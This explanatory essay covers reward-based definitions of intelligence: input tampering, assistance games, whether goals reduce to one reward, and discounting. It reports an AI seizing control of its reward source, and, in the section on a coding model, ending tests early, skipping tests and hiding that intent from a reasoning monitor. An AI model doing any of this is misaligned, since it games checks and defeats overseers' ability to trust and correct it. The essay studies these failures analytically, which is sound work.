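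*The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a popular account of the argument in The Conversation, argues that more energy could always make the camera a little safer from asteroids or meddling humans, so a powerful enough agent would compete with people for all the energy on Earth and win.

In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen goes through the six assumptions behind this conclusion and discusses where they might fail.

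| Assumption | Where it might fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people would | Narrow tasks that a trained habit can handle |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | Agents built specially to violate this, one of which Cohen has designed |
| It has no overwhelming initial bias towards the intended source of reward | A chess program, for which "winning brings reward" is far simpler than any theory about computers on Earth |
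| Testing the hypotheses costs little | Agents that care only about the next few rewards |
| Its possible actions include some that would give it control of the reward | An agent sealed in with its operator, which cares only about rewards paid before the operator leaves |
| A sufficiently advanced agent beats a weaker one in any game that it can win | Cohen thinks this one is clearly true |

Whether the agent tests the camera hypothesis depends heavily on the third and fourth assumptions. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 points per step, and controlling the camera would earn 1.0 if the camera determines the reward. The test takes five steps that earn nothing, so the agent gives up 3 points to run it. If the agent gives the camera hypothesis a 10% chance and cares about the next 1,000 steps, the expected gain is 0.1 × 0.4 × 995, or about 40 points, so it runs the test. If it cares about only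 ten steps, the expected gain is 0.2 points and it doesn't run the test. It also doesn't run the test if it plans for 1,000 steps but gives the camera hypothesis a one-in-a-million chance.

Some remedies change what the agent maximises. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes agents that judge future outcomes by their current reward function, so they have no reason to rewrite it. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) generalises AIXI so that it can pursue goals other than an external reward, though the designer still has to specify the goal.

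The main objection is that training an agent with reward need not make it seek reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues this for policy-gradient methods, which adjust a neural network so that actions that led to reward become more likely. If a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin, the reward strengthens whatever computations led to that, and those are probably about trash. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it, since doing so would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves trash on the floor.

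Turner also rejects the argument that selecting agents for high reward must produce agents that want reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people care more about other things. Cohen replies in Hear This Idea that evolution is slow and can test designs only in real life, while a training algorithm can also use imagined situations. Cohen adds that an agent facing one unfamiliar video game after another must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing. It could then interfere with that observation.

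The two are partly discussing different agents. Turner agrees that AIXI would seize its reward but doubts that real training produces anything like AIXI. Whichever of them is right, AIXI's behavior is a problem for the definition, because AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence. Whether trained systems come to resemble AIXI is an empirical question, and Turner's essay left open the important case of language models. A language model has already been trained on text about reward before its reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward that are already present.

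### The standard model and its critics

Even if the agent never tampers with the reward signal, the designer can choose the wrong thing to reward. In the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig use the term "standard model" for the approach of giving a machine a fixed objective to pursue. They consider it a useful guide for past research but "probably not the right model in the long run." The rules of chess define the objective, but for most real tasks people have to choose one.

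Their example is a self-driving car. Its objective has to balance reaching the destination against safety, because every road carries some risk from other drivers and a car designed only for safety would stay in the garage. So the designer has to put a price on risk. Suppose a trip is worth $20 and one trip in a million ends in a serious crash. If the designer prices a crash at $10 million, the expected cost is $10 and the car sets off. At $30 million, it is $30 and the car never leaves. The designer must also decide how far the car may annoy other drivers.

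Designers can also reward a means as if it were an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy think this mistake is common (*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*). For example, a designer who knows that taxis need fuel might add a small reward for a full tank, and the taxi might then keep returning to petrol stations instead of carrying passengers.

In a laboratory, the designer can reset the system and correct the objective. Russell and Norvig warn that this won't work for capable systems deployed in the world, and that a more intelligent system with the wrong objective does more damage. Even a chess machine is unsafe if it can act beyond the board, because it might blackmail its opponent or bribe the audience to rustle while the opponent is thinking. Such behaviour follows from making victory the only objective, so Russell and Norvig don't regard it as stupid or insane.

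So Russell and Norvig's criticism is compatible with the definition of intelligence, because a machine that wins by blackmail is good at achieving the goal it was given. They object to making that kind of intelligence the aim of the field, when people want machines that pursue human objectives.

### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell proposes a machine that tries to achieve what people want while knowing that it doesn't know exactly what that is. It would learn about their preferences partly from their choices. He made the case to general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019), and the textbook formulates the proposal as an "assistance game" between a person who has an objective and a machine that is initially unsure of it. This uncertainty gives the machine a reason to ask permission and to let people switch it off.

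Suppose the machine is considering an action whose benefit to a person is equally likely to be any value from −40 to +60. Acting at once has an expected benefit of 10, the midpoint of the range. Doing nothing is worth 0. The machine can also propose the action and let the person decide. If the person knows the true benefit, they will approve the action whenever it is positive, which happens 60% of the time, with an average benefit of 30. Letting the person decide is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. This is 8 more than acting at once because the person blocks the harmful cases, which occur 40% of the time and have an average loss of 20 (0.4 × 20 = 8).

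The advantage shrinks as the machine becomes more confident:

| Possible benefit, all values equally likely | Act at once | Let an informed person decide |
|---|---|---|
| −40 to +60 | 10 | 18 |
| −10 to +30 | 10 | 11.25 |
| 0 to +20 | 10 | 10 |

According to the textbook, a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off "if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective." The last row shows that some kinds of uncertainty don't create this incentive. The machine in that row doesn't know how good the action is, but it is sure the action does no harm, so it gains nothing by asking.

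The calculation also assumes that the person knows the true benefit and judges it correctly. If they give the wrong answer with probability e, letting them decide is worth 18 − 26e, which falls below 10 once they are wrong more than about 31% of the time. It assumes that nothing is lost by asking. If the delay loses more than 8 points, the machine should act without asking. Finally, it assumes that the machine's beliefs are roughly right. A machine that wrongly believes the range is 0 to +20 will calculate no benefit from asking, even if the action could do serious harm. This assumption is the most worrying, because the same mistaken belief also leads the machine to calculate no benefit from being open to correction.

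Russell and Norvig also acknowledge that people's choices depend on their preferences in such a complicated way that it is hard to infer the preferences from the choices. They add that people may lack consistent preferences, individually or as a group, in which case it is unclear what the machine should be trying to do. Cohen and colleagues argue that approximate solutions to assistance games can fail in much the same way as reward maximisers, because a machine that learns what people want from some signal may interfere with that signal.

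### A coding model that ended its tests early

In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a reasoning model that earned reward in ways its designers hadn't intended. They were training it on programming tasks and rewarding it when its code passed a set of tests. The model discovered that its code could end the whole process, with the signal for success, before all the tests had run. It also found a way to make the testing software skip tests. The researchers detected this by having another language model read the first one's written reasoning. When they penalized the model during training for reasoning that looked like cheating, it eventually learned to leave its intention out of the reasoning and kept cheating.

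This doesn't settle the disagreement between Cohen and Turner, because the model may have had reward as its goal, or training may only have strengthened a habit that got code past the tests.

Under this definition, a program that exploits faulty tests can count as more intelligent than one that always writes honest code. Suppose three programs each face 100 coding tasks, 40 of which have tests that accept an early exit, and earn one point for each task passed. The first program always writes honest code and passes 60% of the tasks of each kind, so it averages 60 points. The second always exits early and earns 40. The third exits early where that works and otherwise writes honest code as well as the first, so it averages 76 points and ranks as the most intelligent.

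| Program | Reward | Tasks with working code |
|---|---|---|
| Always writes honest code | 60 | 60 |
| Always exits early | 40 | 0 |
| Exits early only where it works | 76 | 36 |

By this definition, the third program is the most intelligent on these tasks, although it produces much less working code than the first. Legg and Hutter would have to accept this, because they care about "how well something works." But cheating doesn't always raise the score. The second program comes last because its habit helps only on the faulty tests.

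If the engineers repair the tests, the first and third programs both score 60 and the second scores 0. An examiner measuring programming ability should therefore discard the third program's extra 16 points, while one measuring the ability to find weaknesses in software should keep them.

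## Whether a goal can be written as a single reward number

Choosing the right thing to reward is possible only if a reward signal can express the intended goal. In 2004, Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, proposed that it always can. His reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives over time. Legg and Hutter make a similar assumption when they use reward to represent goals. If reward can't express some goal, an agent's ability to achieve that goal can't count towards its intelligence under their definition.

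### From preferences to numbers

People usually start with preferences, not numbers. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when one can be turned into the other. They considered preferences over outcomes and over gambles between outcomes, and stated four axioms:

| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent | Serving both justice and mercy, with no view on how they compare |
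| Transitivity | Anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C | Preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea |
| Independence | Anyone who prefers A to B also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, if what happens otherwise is the same | Keeping average energy use within a limit |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing any extra risk of a crash, however small, for a faster trip |

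If someone's preferences satisfy all four conditions, each outcome can be assigned a number, its utility, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. If the preferences break any of the conditions, no such numbers exist.

The continuity axiom also gives a way to find the numbers. Suppose the owner of a vacuum robot cares whether it cleans both rooms, one room or neither. The best outcome, two clean rooms, gets a utility of 1, and the worst, no clean rooms, gets 0. The owner then decides what chance of two clean rooms, with no clean rooms otherwise, would be as good as one clean room for certain. If the answer is 70%, one clean room has a utility of 0.7, and the owner should prefer an 80% chance of two clean rooms to one clean room for certain.

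The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, and a scale from 20 to 120 would represent the same preferences. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, conclude that a reward of 7 gets its meaning only from the preferences it represents. A definition that adds up rewards from different environments therefore needs a convention about scale, such as Legg and Hutter's range of 0 to 1.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) applies these axioms to preferences over an agent's possible histories. If the preferences satisfy the axioms, every history has a utility, and the agent's reward at each step can be the change in that utility. For example, if cleaning one room raises the utility from 0 to 0.7 and cleaning the other raises it to 1, the rewards are 0.7 and 0.3, which add up to the utility of the whole history. So Sutton's hypothesis holds for every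 goal that satisfies the four axioms, as long as the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. Computing such a reward can require remembering the entire past.

### The extra condition on preferences over time

Most work in reinforcement learning uses a simpler kind of reward, called Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues found exactly which preferences it can express. They must satisfy the four axioms and a fifth, which concerns what happens when the same step comes before two different futures, A and B. Writing u for utility, the condition is:

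u(step, then A) − u(step, then B) = γ × [u(A) − u(B)]

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that may depend on the step but not on A or B. An earlier step can shrink or remove the difference between two futures, but can't enlarge or reverse it.

If B is an empty future, with a utility of 0, the condition becomes u(step, then A) = u(step) + γ × u(A), so the reward for a step is the utility of that step by itself. Applying this repeatedly gives the utility of a whole history as r₁ + γ₁r₂ + γ₁γ₂r₃ + …, where γ₁ is the discount for the first step, γ₂ for the second, and so on. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy the five axioms if and only if they have rewards and discounts of this form, and published a version of the proof for the proof checker Lean.

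They also give an efficient procedure for recovering the reward and the discount factor from preferences. If one hour of cleaning is worth 10 and two hours in a row are worth 19, the reward is 10 and the discount factor is 0.9, because 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19.

This is more flexible than the usual formula, which applies the same discount at every step. A discount factor of 1 at every step gives the plain sum of rewards, and a factor of 0 at some step removes all later rewards from the total, as at the end of a game.

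### A rule that Markov reward can't express

Suppose an agent walks through a red room and then a blue room, turning left or right in each, and its designer wants it to turn the same way both times. Both "left, left" and "right, right" should score higher than either mixed policy. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar example to show that Markov reward can't express every task.

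Let the rewards in the red room be a for left and b for right, and in the blue room c for left and d for right.

| Policy | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Left, left | a + c |
| Right, right | b + d |
| Left, right | a + d |
| Right, left | b + c |

The two matching policies together earn a + b + c + d, and so do the two mixed policies. If each matching policy earned more than each mixed one, the matching pair would earn more in total. So no choice of rewards works. Discounting the blue room by a fixed factor doesn't help, because it multiplies c and d by the same amount.

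Letting the discount depend on the first turn doesn't help either. "Left, left" can beat "left, right" only if turning left in the blue room yields more reward than turning right, but "right, right" can beat "right, left" only if turning right there yields more. The designer's preference between the two turns in the blue room reverses when the first turn changes, which the fifth axiom forbids.

A Markov reward can still get an agent to obey the rule. If every left turn earns one point, "left, left" earns 2, the mixed policies earn 1 and "right, right" earns 0, so an agent that maximises reward will turn left twice. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a Markov reward can make any single policy optimal if that policy always takes the same action in the same state. But a measure of intelligence also has to rank agents that fall short of the best.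 Under this reward, an agent that always turns right obeys the rule but scores less than agents that break it.

Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable Markov reward, and the share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

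They also devised efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward function or establish that none exists. Citing this work, McGill University's *Reward is Enough* lecture slides describe finding the right reward function as "surprisingly easy" in certain circumstances, but the designer must already know how the environment works and which behaviour is acceptable. Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them.

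### Adding a memory

The two-room rule is easy to express if the reward can depend on the previous turn. The agent earns 1 in the blue room if it repeats its previous turn and 0 otherwise, so both matching policies earn 1 and both mixed policies earn 0. To make this a Markov reward, the designer can treat "blue room after a left turn" and "blue room after a right turn" as separate situations. Bowling and colleagues credit this kind of fix to *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022).

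The drawback is that there are now three situations instead of two. To penalise every change of direction in a long series of rooms, it is enough to remember the last turn, which roughly doubles the number of situations. A rule that depends on the whole sequence of turns requires many more, since there are 1,024 possible sequences after ten turns and over a million after twenty. A learning agent would meet most of these situations rarely or never, so it would have little experience to learn from. *Rewarding Behaviors* presents an algorithm that constructs the enlarged set of situations automatically, but the agent still has to learn what to do in them.

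This drawback matters to people who build agents, but it doesn't limit Legg and Hutter's definition, which already lets policies and environments depend on the whole history. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that the reward in AIXI's setting can be any computable function.

### The case for several rewards

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues argue that an intelligent agent needs a separate reward for each of its objectives. They were responding to a paper by David Silver, Sutton and others, who proposed that maximising a single reward could produce every ability associated with intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues point out that animals have several drives, including hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain. An animal needs to respond to pain immediately but can go hungry for hours or days. It also values food more when it is hungry, so food has no fixed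 value relative to water.

This shows that a fixed exchange rate is a poor model of an animal, but it doesn't count against a single reward, because the rate can depend on the animal's condition. For example, a meal could earn 5 when the animal is hungry and 1 when it is full. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) rejects the reward hypothesis on other grounds, but accepts that having many drives is not enough to refute it.

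Vamplew and colleagues are on firmer ground when they criticise weighted sums. Suppose a taxi can drive in three ways, each with a mark out of 10 for safety and for speed:

| Driving style | Safety | Speed | Equal-weight average | Lower of the two marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Reckless | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A passenger who doesn't want to sacrifice either aim will choose the balanced style, but that style never has the highest weighted average. It scores 4, while one of the extreme styles scores at least 5 whatever the weights. If each trip is instead scored by the lower of its two marks, the balanced style comes out highest. That score is also a single number, so the example counts against adding objectives together but not against having one reward.

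They also argue that designing an agent to learn about safety and speed separately lets it adjust at once if its owner's priorities change, and report what it gave up when something goes wrong. In one of their examples, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory. A system that tracks animal safety, human safety and production separately could recognise that it has never had to trade them off in this way, and shut down or ask a person.

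They also worry that an agent with a single objective will pursue it at the expense of everything else. Separate rewards help only if the designer remembers to include what matters, because an agent can ignore an omitted objective just as easily when the rewards are kept separate as when they are added into one number.

These are good reasons to build agents that track several quantities. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) goes further and proposes replacing the reward function with goals and constraints, partly to make an agent's plans easier to interpret. An examiner can still give one score to an agent that uses several rewards internally, or none.

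### Goals about averages, risk and possibility

Some goals can't be reduced to a single reward even with unlimited memory. Suppose a vacuum robot's owner wants as many clean rooms as possible, provided that expected energy use is at most 10 units a day.

| Plan | Expected rooms cleaned | Expected energy | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| Strong | 10 | 15 | No |
| Coin toss between gentle and staying off | 2 | 3 | Yes |
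| Coin toss between strong and staying off | 5 | 7.5 | Yes |

The owner prefers gentle to strong, because strong exceeds the limit. But the owner also prefers a coin toss between strong and staying off to a coin toss between gentle and staying off. These preferences violate the independence axiom, so no assignment of utilities to histories can represent them. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with constraints on expected totals can fall outside the reward hypothesis.

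Whether a single reward number can express the limit depends on how the limit is worded. If the owner wants every day to stay within 10 units, a day that exceeds the limit can score 0. A limit on the robot's average over a whole year also works if the score covers the year, because the average can then be calculated from a single history. The difficulty arises only when the limit applies to the average over all the histories that might have happened.

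Skalse and Abate proved that when a goal combines the expected totals of several rewards, a single Markov reward can rank policies the same way only if the goal is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of those totals. Apart from trivial cases, this excludes maximising the smallest expected total, maximising the number of totals that reach a threshold, and giving one reward strict priority over another.

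Giving one goal strict priority over another breaks the continuity axiom. A taxi designer who puts safety first, whatever the loss of time, can't set a price on a crash. For a fixed list of routes, a very high price may have the same effect as strict priority. If no trip is worth more than $20 and the crash risks of any two routes differ by at least one in a million, any price above $20 million will favour the safer route. If the risks differ by less than that, the same price can favour the riskier route.

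Risk aversion is easier to accommodate. Skalse and Abate describe a choice between 5 points for certain and an even chance of 11 points or nothing. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, but a cautious person may reasonably refuse it. One way to represent this caution is to maximise the expected square root of the person's total points. For someone starting from zero, that value is 2.24 with the safe option and 1.66 with the gamble, so they choose the safe option. For someone who already has 100 points, the values are 10.25 and 10.27, so they take the gamble.

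The right choice therefore depends on how much the agent has already earned. Skalse and Abate proved that no Markov reward can reproduce this caution in general, at least when the discount factor is 0.5 or more. A reward with memory can reproduce it by giving the agent the increase in the square root of the running total.

Subtracting the variance from the average is another way to express caution, and memory doesn't fully fix the problems with this method. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, remembering an earlier reward is enough to recover the best policy. But a coin toss between 3 points and 0 has an average of 1.5 and a variance of 2.25, so it scores −0.75, which is worse than a certain 0. Someone who scores options this way also violates independence, because they prefer 3 points to 0 but prefer a certain 0 to an even chance of 3 or 0.

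Skalse and Abate also consider instructions about what an agent *could* do, such as "always be able to return to the start". A designer with a map of a building can penalise every place the agent couldn't get back from. But those penalties would be wrong in another building, and no single ordinary reward function expresses the instruction everywhere. This is a problem for someone training a robot for unknown places, but less of a problem for Legg and Hutter, because each of their environments supplies its own rewards.

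The abstract of *The Reward Hypothesis is False* presents multi-objective, risk-averse and modal tasks (those about what is possible) as a disproof of Sutton's hypothesis. That goes too far, because the proofs it describes concern Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step, and Sutton's wording doesn't require rewards to be Markov.

### Whether every trade-off defines a single scale

Defenders of a single reward can reply that an agent has to act, and that its choices reveal how it trades one aim against another. A taxi that accepts a certain extra risk to save five minutes has implicitly treated the time saved as worth that risk. If all its trade-offs satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, they already define a single scale. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that, in practice, a list of rewards can be collapsed into one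 if we know how to combine them.

A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Skalse and Abate compare with their own result, strengthens the reply. Suppose each objective has its own utility, the overall preferences satisfy the axioms, and two gambles are equally good overall whenever they are equally good for every objective. Then the overall utility must be a weighted sum of the objectives' utilities. The passenger who likes balanced trips avoids this conclusion by rejecting the last assumption. A coin toss between the cautious and reckless styles has an expected mark of 5 on each aim, but the passenger would much prefer a trip certain to score 5 on both.

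The reply is convincing for consistent trade-offs, but it assumes the consistency that critics question. Bowling and colleagues note that any goal a list of rewards can express but a single reward cannot must violate at least one of the axioms. Whether the violation is a defect in the goal depends on the axiom. Circular preferences are hard to defend because they leave no best option. Having no view on how justice compares with mercy is easier to defend, and if an agent is forced to choose between them, its choice may not reflect a preference.

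### When an agent's predictions run out

Expected utility also requires probabilities for what happens next, but the probabilities AIXI gives to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. This is because AIXI forecasts by weighing all the programs that might be producing its observations, and some of these programs stop producing output. No algorithm can identify all such programs in advance.

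The missing probability is usually interpreted as the chance that the agent dies and earns no more reward. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that it could equally represent ignorance about what comes next. The agent can then value each policy as if the missing probability belonged to the worst possible continuation.

In one of their examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives a reward of 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the reward is given. The weights on successive rewards are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on.

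| Policy | Missing probability means death | Missing probability means ignorance; lowest possible reward is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1 | 1 |
| Always risky | 2/3 | 4/3 |

If the lowest possible reward is 0, the two interpretations agree, because the worst continuation gives no reward, the same as death. In this example every reward is at least 1, so even the worst continuation gives more reward than death, and the risky policy scores higher.

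If the agent can die, the zero point of the scale is also no longer arbitrary. Subtracting 3 from every reward in the example makes the safe policy worth −2 and the risky one −1/3 under the death interpretation. The agent now does better by risking death, because death ends its losses. Legg and Hutter's range of 0 to 1 avoids this problem, since an agent that never receives a negative reward can't gain by ending the interaction.

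Wyeth and Hutter also describe a goal for which no policy is best. An agent gets a reward of 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t, and there is no discounting. Pressing it at step 10 gives 0.9 and at step 100 gives 0.99, so it is always better to wait longer, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. They rule out such cases by requiring that events in the distant future make little difference to a history's utility, and prove that a best policy then exists.

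### Which goals the definition covers

Legg and Hutter's definition can cover a goal if an examiner can compute a score for each history, keep the scores within a fixed range, and accept that a higher expected score is always better. The examples in this table show how much depends on letting the reward use the agent's history:

| Goal | Markov reward | Reward based on the whole history |
|---|---|---|
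| Clean as many rooms as possible | Yes | Yes |
| Turn the same way in both rooms | No | Yes |
| Refuse gambles unless already well ahead | No | Yes |
| Never enter a room with no way back | Yes, with a map | Yes, with a map |
| Keep expected energy use within a limit | No | No |
| Put safety first, whatever the loss of time | No | No |
| Serve two values without comparing them | No | No |

The definition also excludes goals about what an agent would do in situations it never reaches. In an example from Abel and colleagues, two policies differ only in a state that the agent can't enter. Both produce the same history, so no reward can favour one over the other. Groups whose members rank outcomes differently may have no consistent goal to score. People also often depart from the axioms, although Bowling and colleagues point out that inconsistent behaviour doesn't prove that the underlying goal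 is inconsistent.

If a goal can't be written as a single reward number, the examiner has to choose a substitute, such as a penalty for crashes instead of strict priority for safety. A taxi that refuses every avoidable risk may then score lower than one that accepts some risk to save time, even if both are equally good at driving.

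## What counts as long-term reward and as improvement

Once an examiner has expressed a goal as a reward, they still have to decide how to add up the rewards over time. Legg and Hutter illustrate the problem with two agents. One, which we can call the settler, quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle and keeps doing it. The other, the explorer, tries different actions for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 per cycle on average, and earns 1.0 per cycle from then on.

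After 100 cycles the settler has 90 points and the explorer has 80 × 0.2 + 20 = 36. The explorer then gains 0.1 points on the settler each cycle. They are level at cycle 640, with 576 points each, and after 1,000 cycles the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Which agent is better depends on how much the examiner values early reward compared with late reward.

### Ways of adding up reward

The simplest method is to add up the reward over a fixed number of cycles. This works well for a task with a natural end, such as a game or a working shift. In the example, the settler earns more total reward over any horizon shorter than 640 cycles. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, points out that the agent's lifetime is often unknown in advance, because people keep a system running longer if it performs well.

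The horizon can also move with the agent, so that the agent always considers the next few cycles, as many chess programs do. But this can make an agent postpone things forever. Wyeth and Hutter's button gives a reward of 1 − 1/t if pressed at step t. An agent that considers only the current step and the next one never presses it, because waiting one more step would always give a larger reward.

Geometric discounting avoids this problem by multiplying a reward by a discount factor γ once for each cycle of delay. With γ = 0.95, the best time to press the button is step 5, and this is still true when step 5 arrives. A reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 if it is ten cycles away and about 0.004 if it is 100 cycles away.

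Legg and Hutter give the effective horizon as 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 cycles here. About 36% of the total weight lies beyond this horizon, so it isn't a sharp limit. Hutter also uses a stricter measure, the number of cycles that carry half the weight, which is about 14.

To compare the two agents, we can divide each discounted total by the sum of the weights, so that a steady reward of 0.9 has a value of 0.9. The explorer's value is then 0.2 + 0.8 × γ⁸⁰. This exceeds 0.9 only if γ⁸⁰ exceeds 0.875, which requires a discount factor above about 0.9983, or a horizon longer than about 600 cycles. Legg and Hutter object that any fixed horizon is too short for some task. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

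Near-harmonic discounting gives cycle i a weight of 1/i². At cycle k, about half the remaining weight lies in the next k cycles, so the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. Legg and Hutter compare this with people, who at age k rarely plan more than k years ahead. With this discounting, the examiner also doesn't have to choose a time scale.

However, a new agent is then very short-sighted. The first 80 cycles carry more than 99% of the weight, so the explorer's value is only about 0.21. An agent that used these weights and knew what exploring would bring should earn 0.9 for about 1,160 cycles before exploring. This delay is odd for a learner, because knowledge gained early is useful for longer.

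Rewards during the learning period don't affect the long-run average. The explorer scores 1.0 against 0.9, and would do so even if exploring took a million cycles. Sometimes the long-run average doesn't exist. In one of Hutter's examples, the reward is 1 for one cycle, 0 for two, 1 for four, 0 for eight and so on, so the average keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds.

| Way of adding up reward | Settler | Explorer |
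|---|---|---|
| Average over 100 cycles | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Average over 1,000 cycles | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Geometric, discount factor 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| Geometric, discount factor 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Near-harmonic | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| Long-run average | 0.90 | 1.00 |

These methods differ mainly in how much they count the learning period. Hutter proved that if an agent's long-run average reward and the discounted value of its future rewards both converge over time, they converge to the same number, as long as the discount weights never increase and have a finite sum. That number is 0.9 for the settler and 1.0 for the explorer.

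### A limit on total reward

Legg and Hutter solve this by dropping discounting and considering only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1. An agent's value is then its expected total reward. The settler's total would exceed 1 in the second cycle, so the examiner would have to scale the rewards down. Legg and Hutter suggest doing this with geometric or harmonic discounting.

The discount still has to be chosen, but the choice is now part of the environment. If the examiner scales the rewards with a discount factor of 0.99, the settler wins by 0.90 to 0.56. With a factor of 0.999, the explorer wins by 0.94 to 0.90. Legg and Hutter's definition has the advantage of including both of these environments, along with others that give no reward for the first 10,000 cycles, so no single horizon applies to all of them. The overall value of patience depends on how much weight each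 environment gets.

The limit on total reward also has a drawback, because no environment can give the same positive reward forever and the long-run average reward is zero for every agent in every environment. An agent's eventual level of performance therefore matters only while there is still reward left to earn.

### The playground slide

Legg and Hutter use a playground slide to show why an agent has to plan ahead. At the bottom, the agent can rest or climb. Resting in cycle k earns 2⁻ᵏ⁻⁴, and climbing earns nothing. An agent at the top slides down in the next cycle whatever it does, and sliding in cycle k earns 2⁻ᵏ. These rewards halve each cycle, which keeps the total below 1.

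Resting in cycles 1 and 2 earns 1/32 + 1/64, or about 0.047. Climbing in cycle 1 and sliding in cycle 2 earns 0 + 1/4, or 0.25. An agent that considers only its next reward never climbs on purpose, because resting earns 1/32 and climbing earns 0, but an agent that considers its next two rewards climbs every time.

The simple learning agents that Legg and Hutter describe choose what looks best 90% of the time and act at random otherwise, so even the short-sighted ones sometimes climb by accident. If the agents already know the rewards, their expected totals are:

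| Agent | Expected total reward |
|---|---|
| Always rests | 0.063 |
| Considers one reward, acts at random 10% of the time | 0.082 |
| Always acts at random | 0.225 |
| Considers two rewards, acts at random 10% of the time | 0.324 |
| Always climbs | 0.333 |

The short-sighted agent does worse than one that acts entirely at random, because it uses its knowledge to avoid climbing. Legg and Hutter expect random agents to have the lowest universal intelligence of any agents that aren't trying to fail, but that claim is about performance across many environments and doesn't hold in every one.

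Chen sees an advantage in scoring agents at each step, because frequent scores give better evidence that an agent's choices caused its success. Similarly, people trust an investment adviser with steady short-term returns more than one with large gains and losses. In the slide example, though, scoring each step by its reward would penalize every climb, just as it would penalize a child for waiting for a second marshmallow. The examiner can record every reward but judge the agent by the total, then change the rewards for resting and sliding to see whether the agent still makes the better choice.

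### Three meanings of improvement

When people say that an intelligent agent improves its results, they may mean that it reaches a high level of reward, that it does much better than some baseline, or that it learns quickly. A common baseline is an agent that acts at random. Researchers often use regret to measure how much expected reward an agent loses while learning, compared with the best policy. An agent that learns quickly has less time to build up regret.

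Suppose that in the environment the settler and explorer share, acting at random earns a reward of 0.2 per cycle and the best policy earns 1.0 per cycle from the start.

| Measure | Settler | Explorer | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward per cycle at the end | 0.9 | 1.0 | Explorer |
| Gain over random action, 100 cycles | 70 | 16 | Settler |
| Regret, 100 cycles | 10 | 64 | Settler |
| Gain over random action, 1,000 cycles | 700 | 736 | Explorer |
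| Regret, 1,000 cycles | 100 | 64 | Explorer |

In a single environment, gain and regret always rank agents the same way over the same period, because both compare an agent's total with a fixed number. They can disagree when agents face different tasks. Suppose acting at random earns 0.8 a cycle in the settler's task but only 0.1 in the explorer's, and the best policy earns 1.0 in both. After 100 cycles, the settler has gained 90 − 80 = 10 points over random action and the explorer has gained 36 − 10 = 26. The explorer is better by that measure, but the settler has less regret, 10 points compared with 64.

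Researchers also look at how fast regret grows. The settler's regret rises by 0.1 every cycle, while the explorer's stops growing at 64. Researchers call a type of problem learnable if some algorithm's regret is guaranteed to grow more slowly than time, so that its average loss per step approaches zero.

Such an agent may still make mistakes forever. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of an agent with two levers, one that gives an average reward of 1 and one that gives 0. The agent pulls the bad lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. It therefore makes ten mistakes in the first 1,000 steps and only 20 in the first million.

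Legg and Hutter's total counts all the reward an agent receives from the first cycle onwards, including while it is learning, and doesn't measure the final level of reward separately. Within one environment, the total therefore ranks agents exactly as gain or regret over the whole interaction would. Their combined score does the same, because subtracting the random agent's score would lower every agent's score by the same amount.

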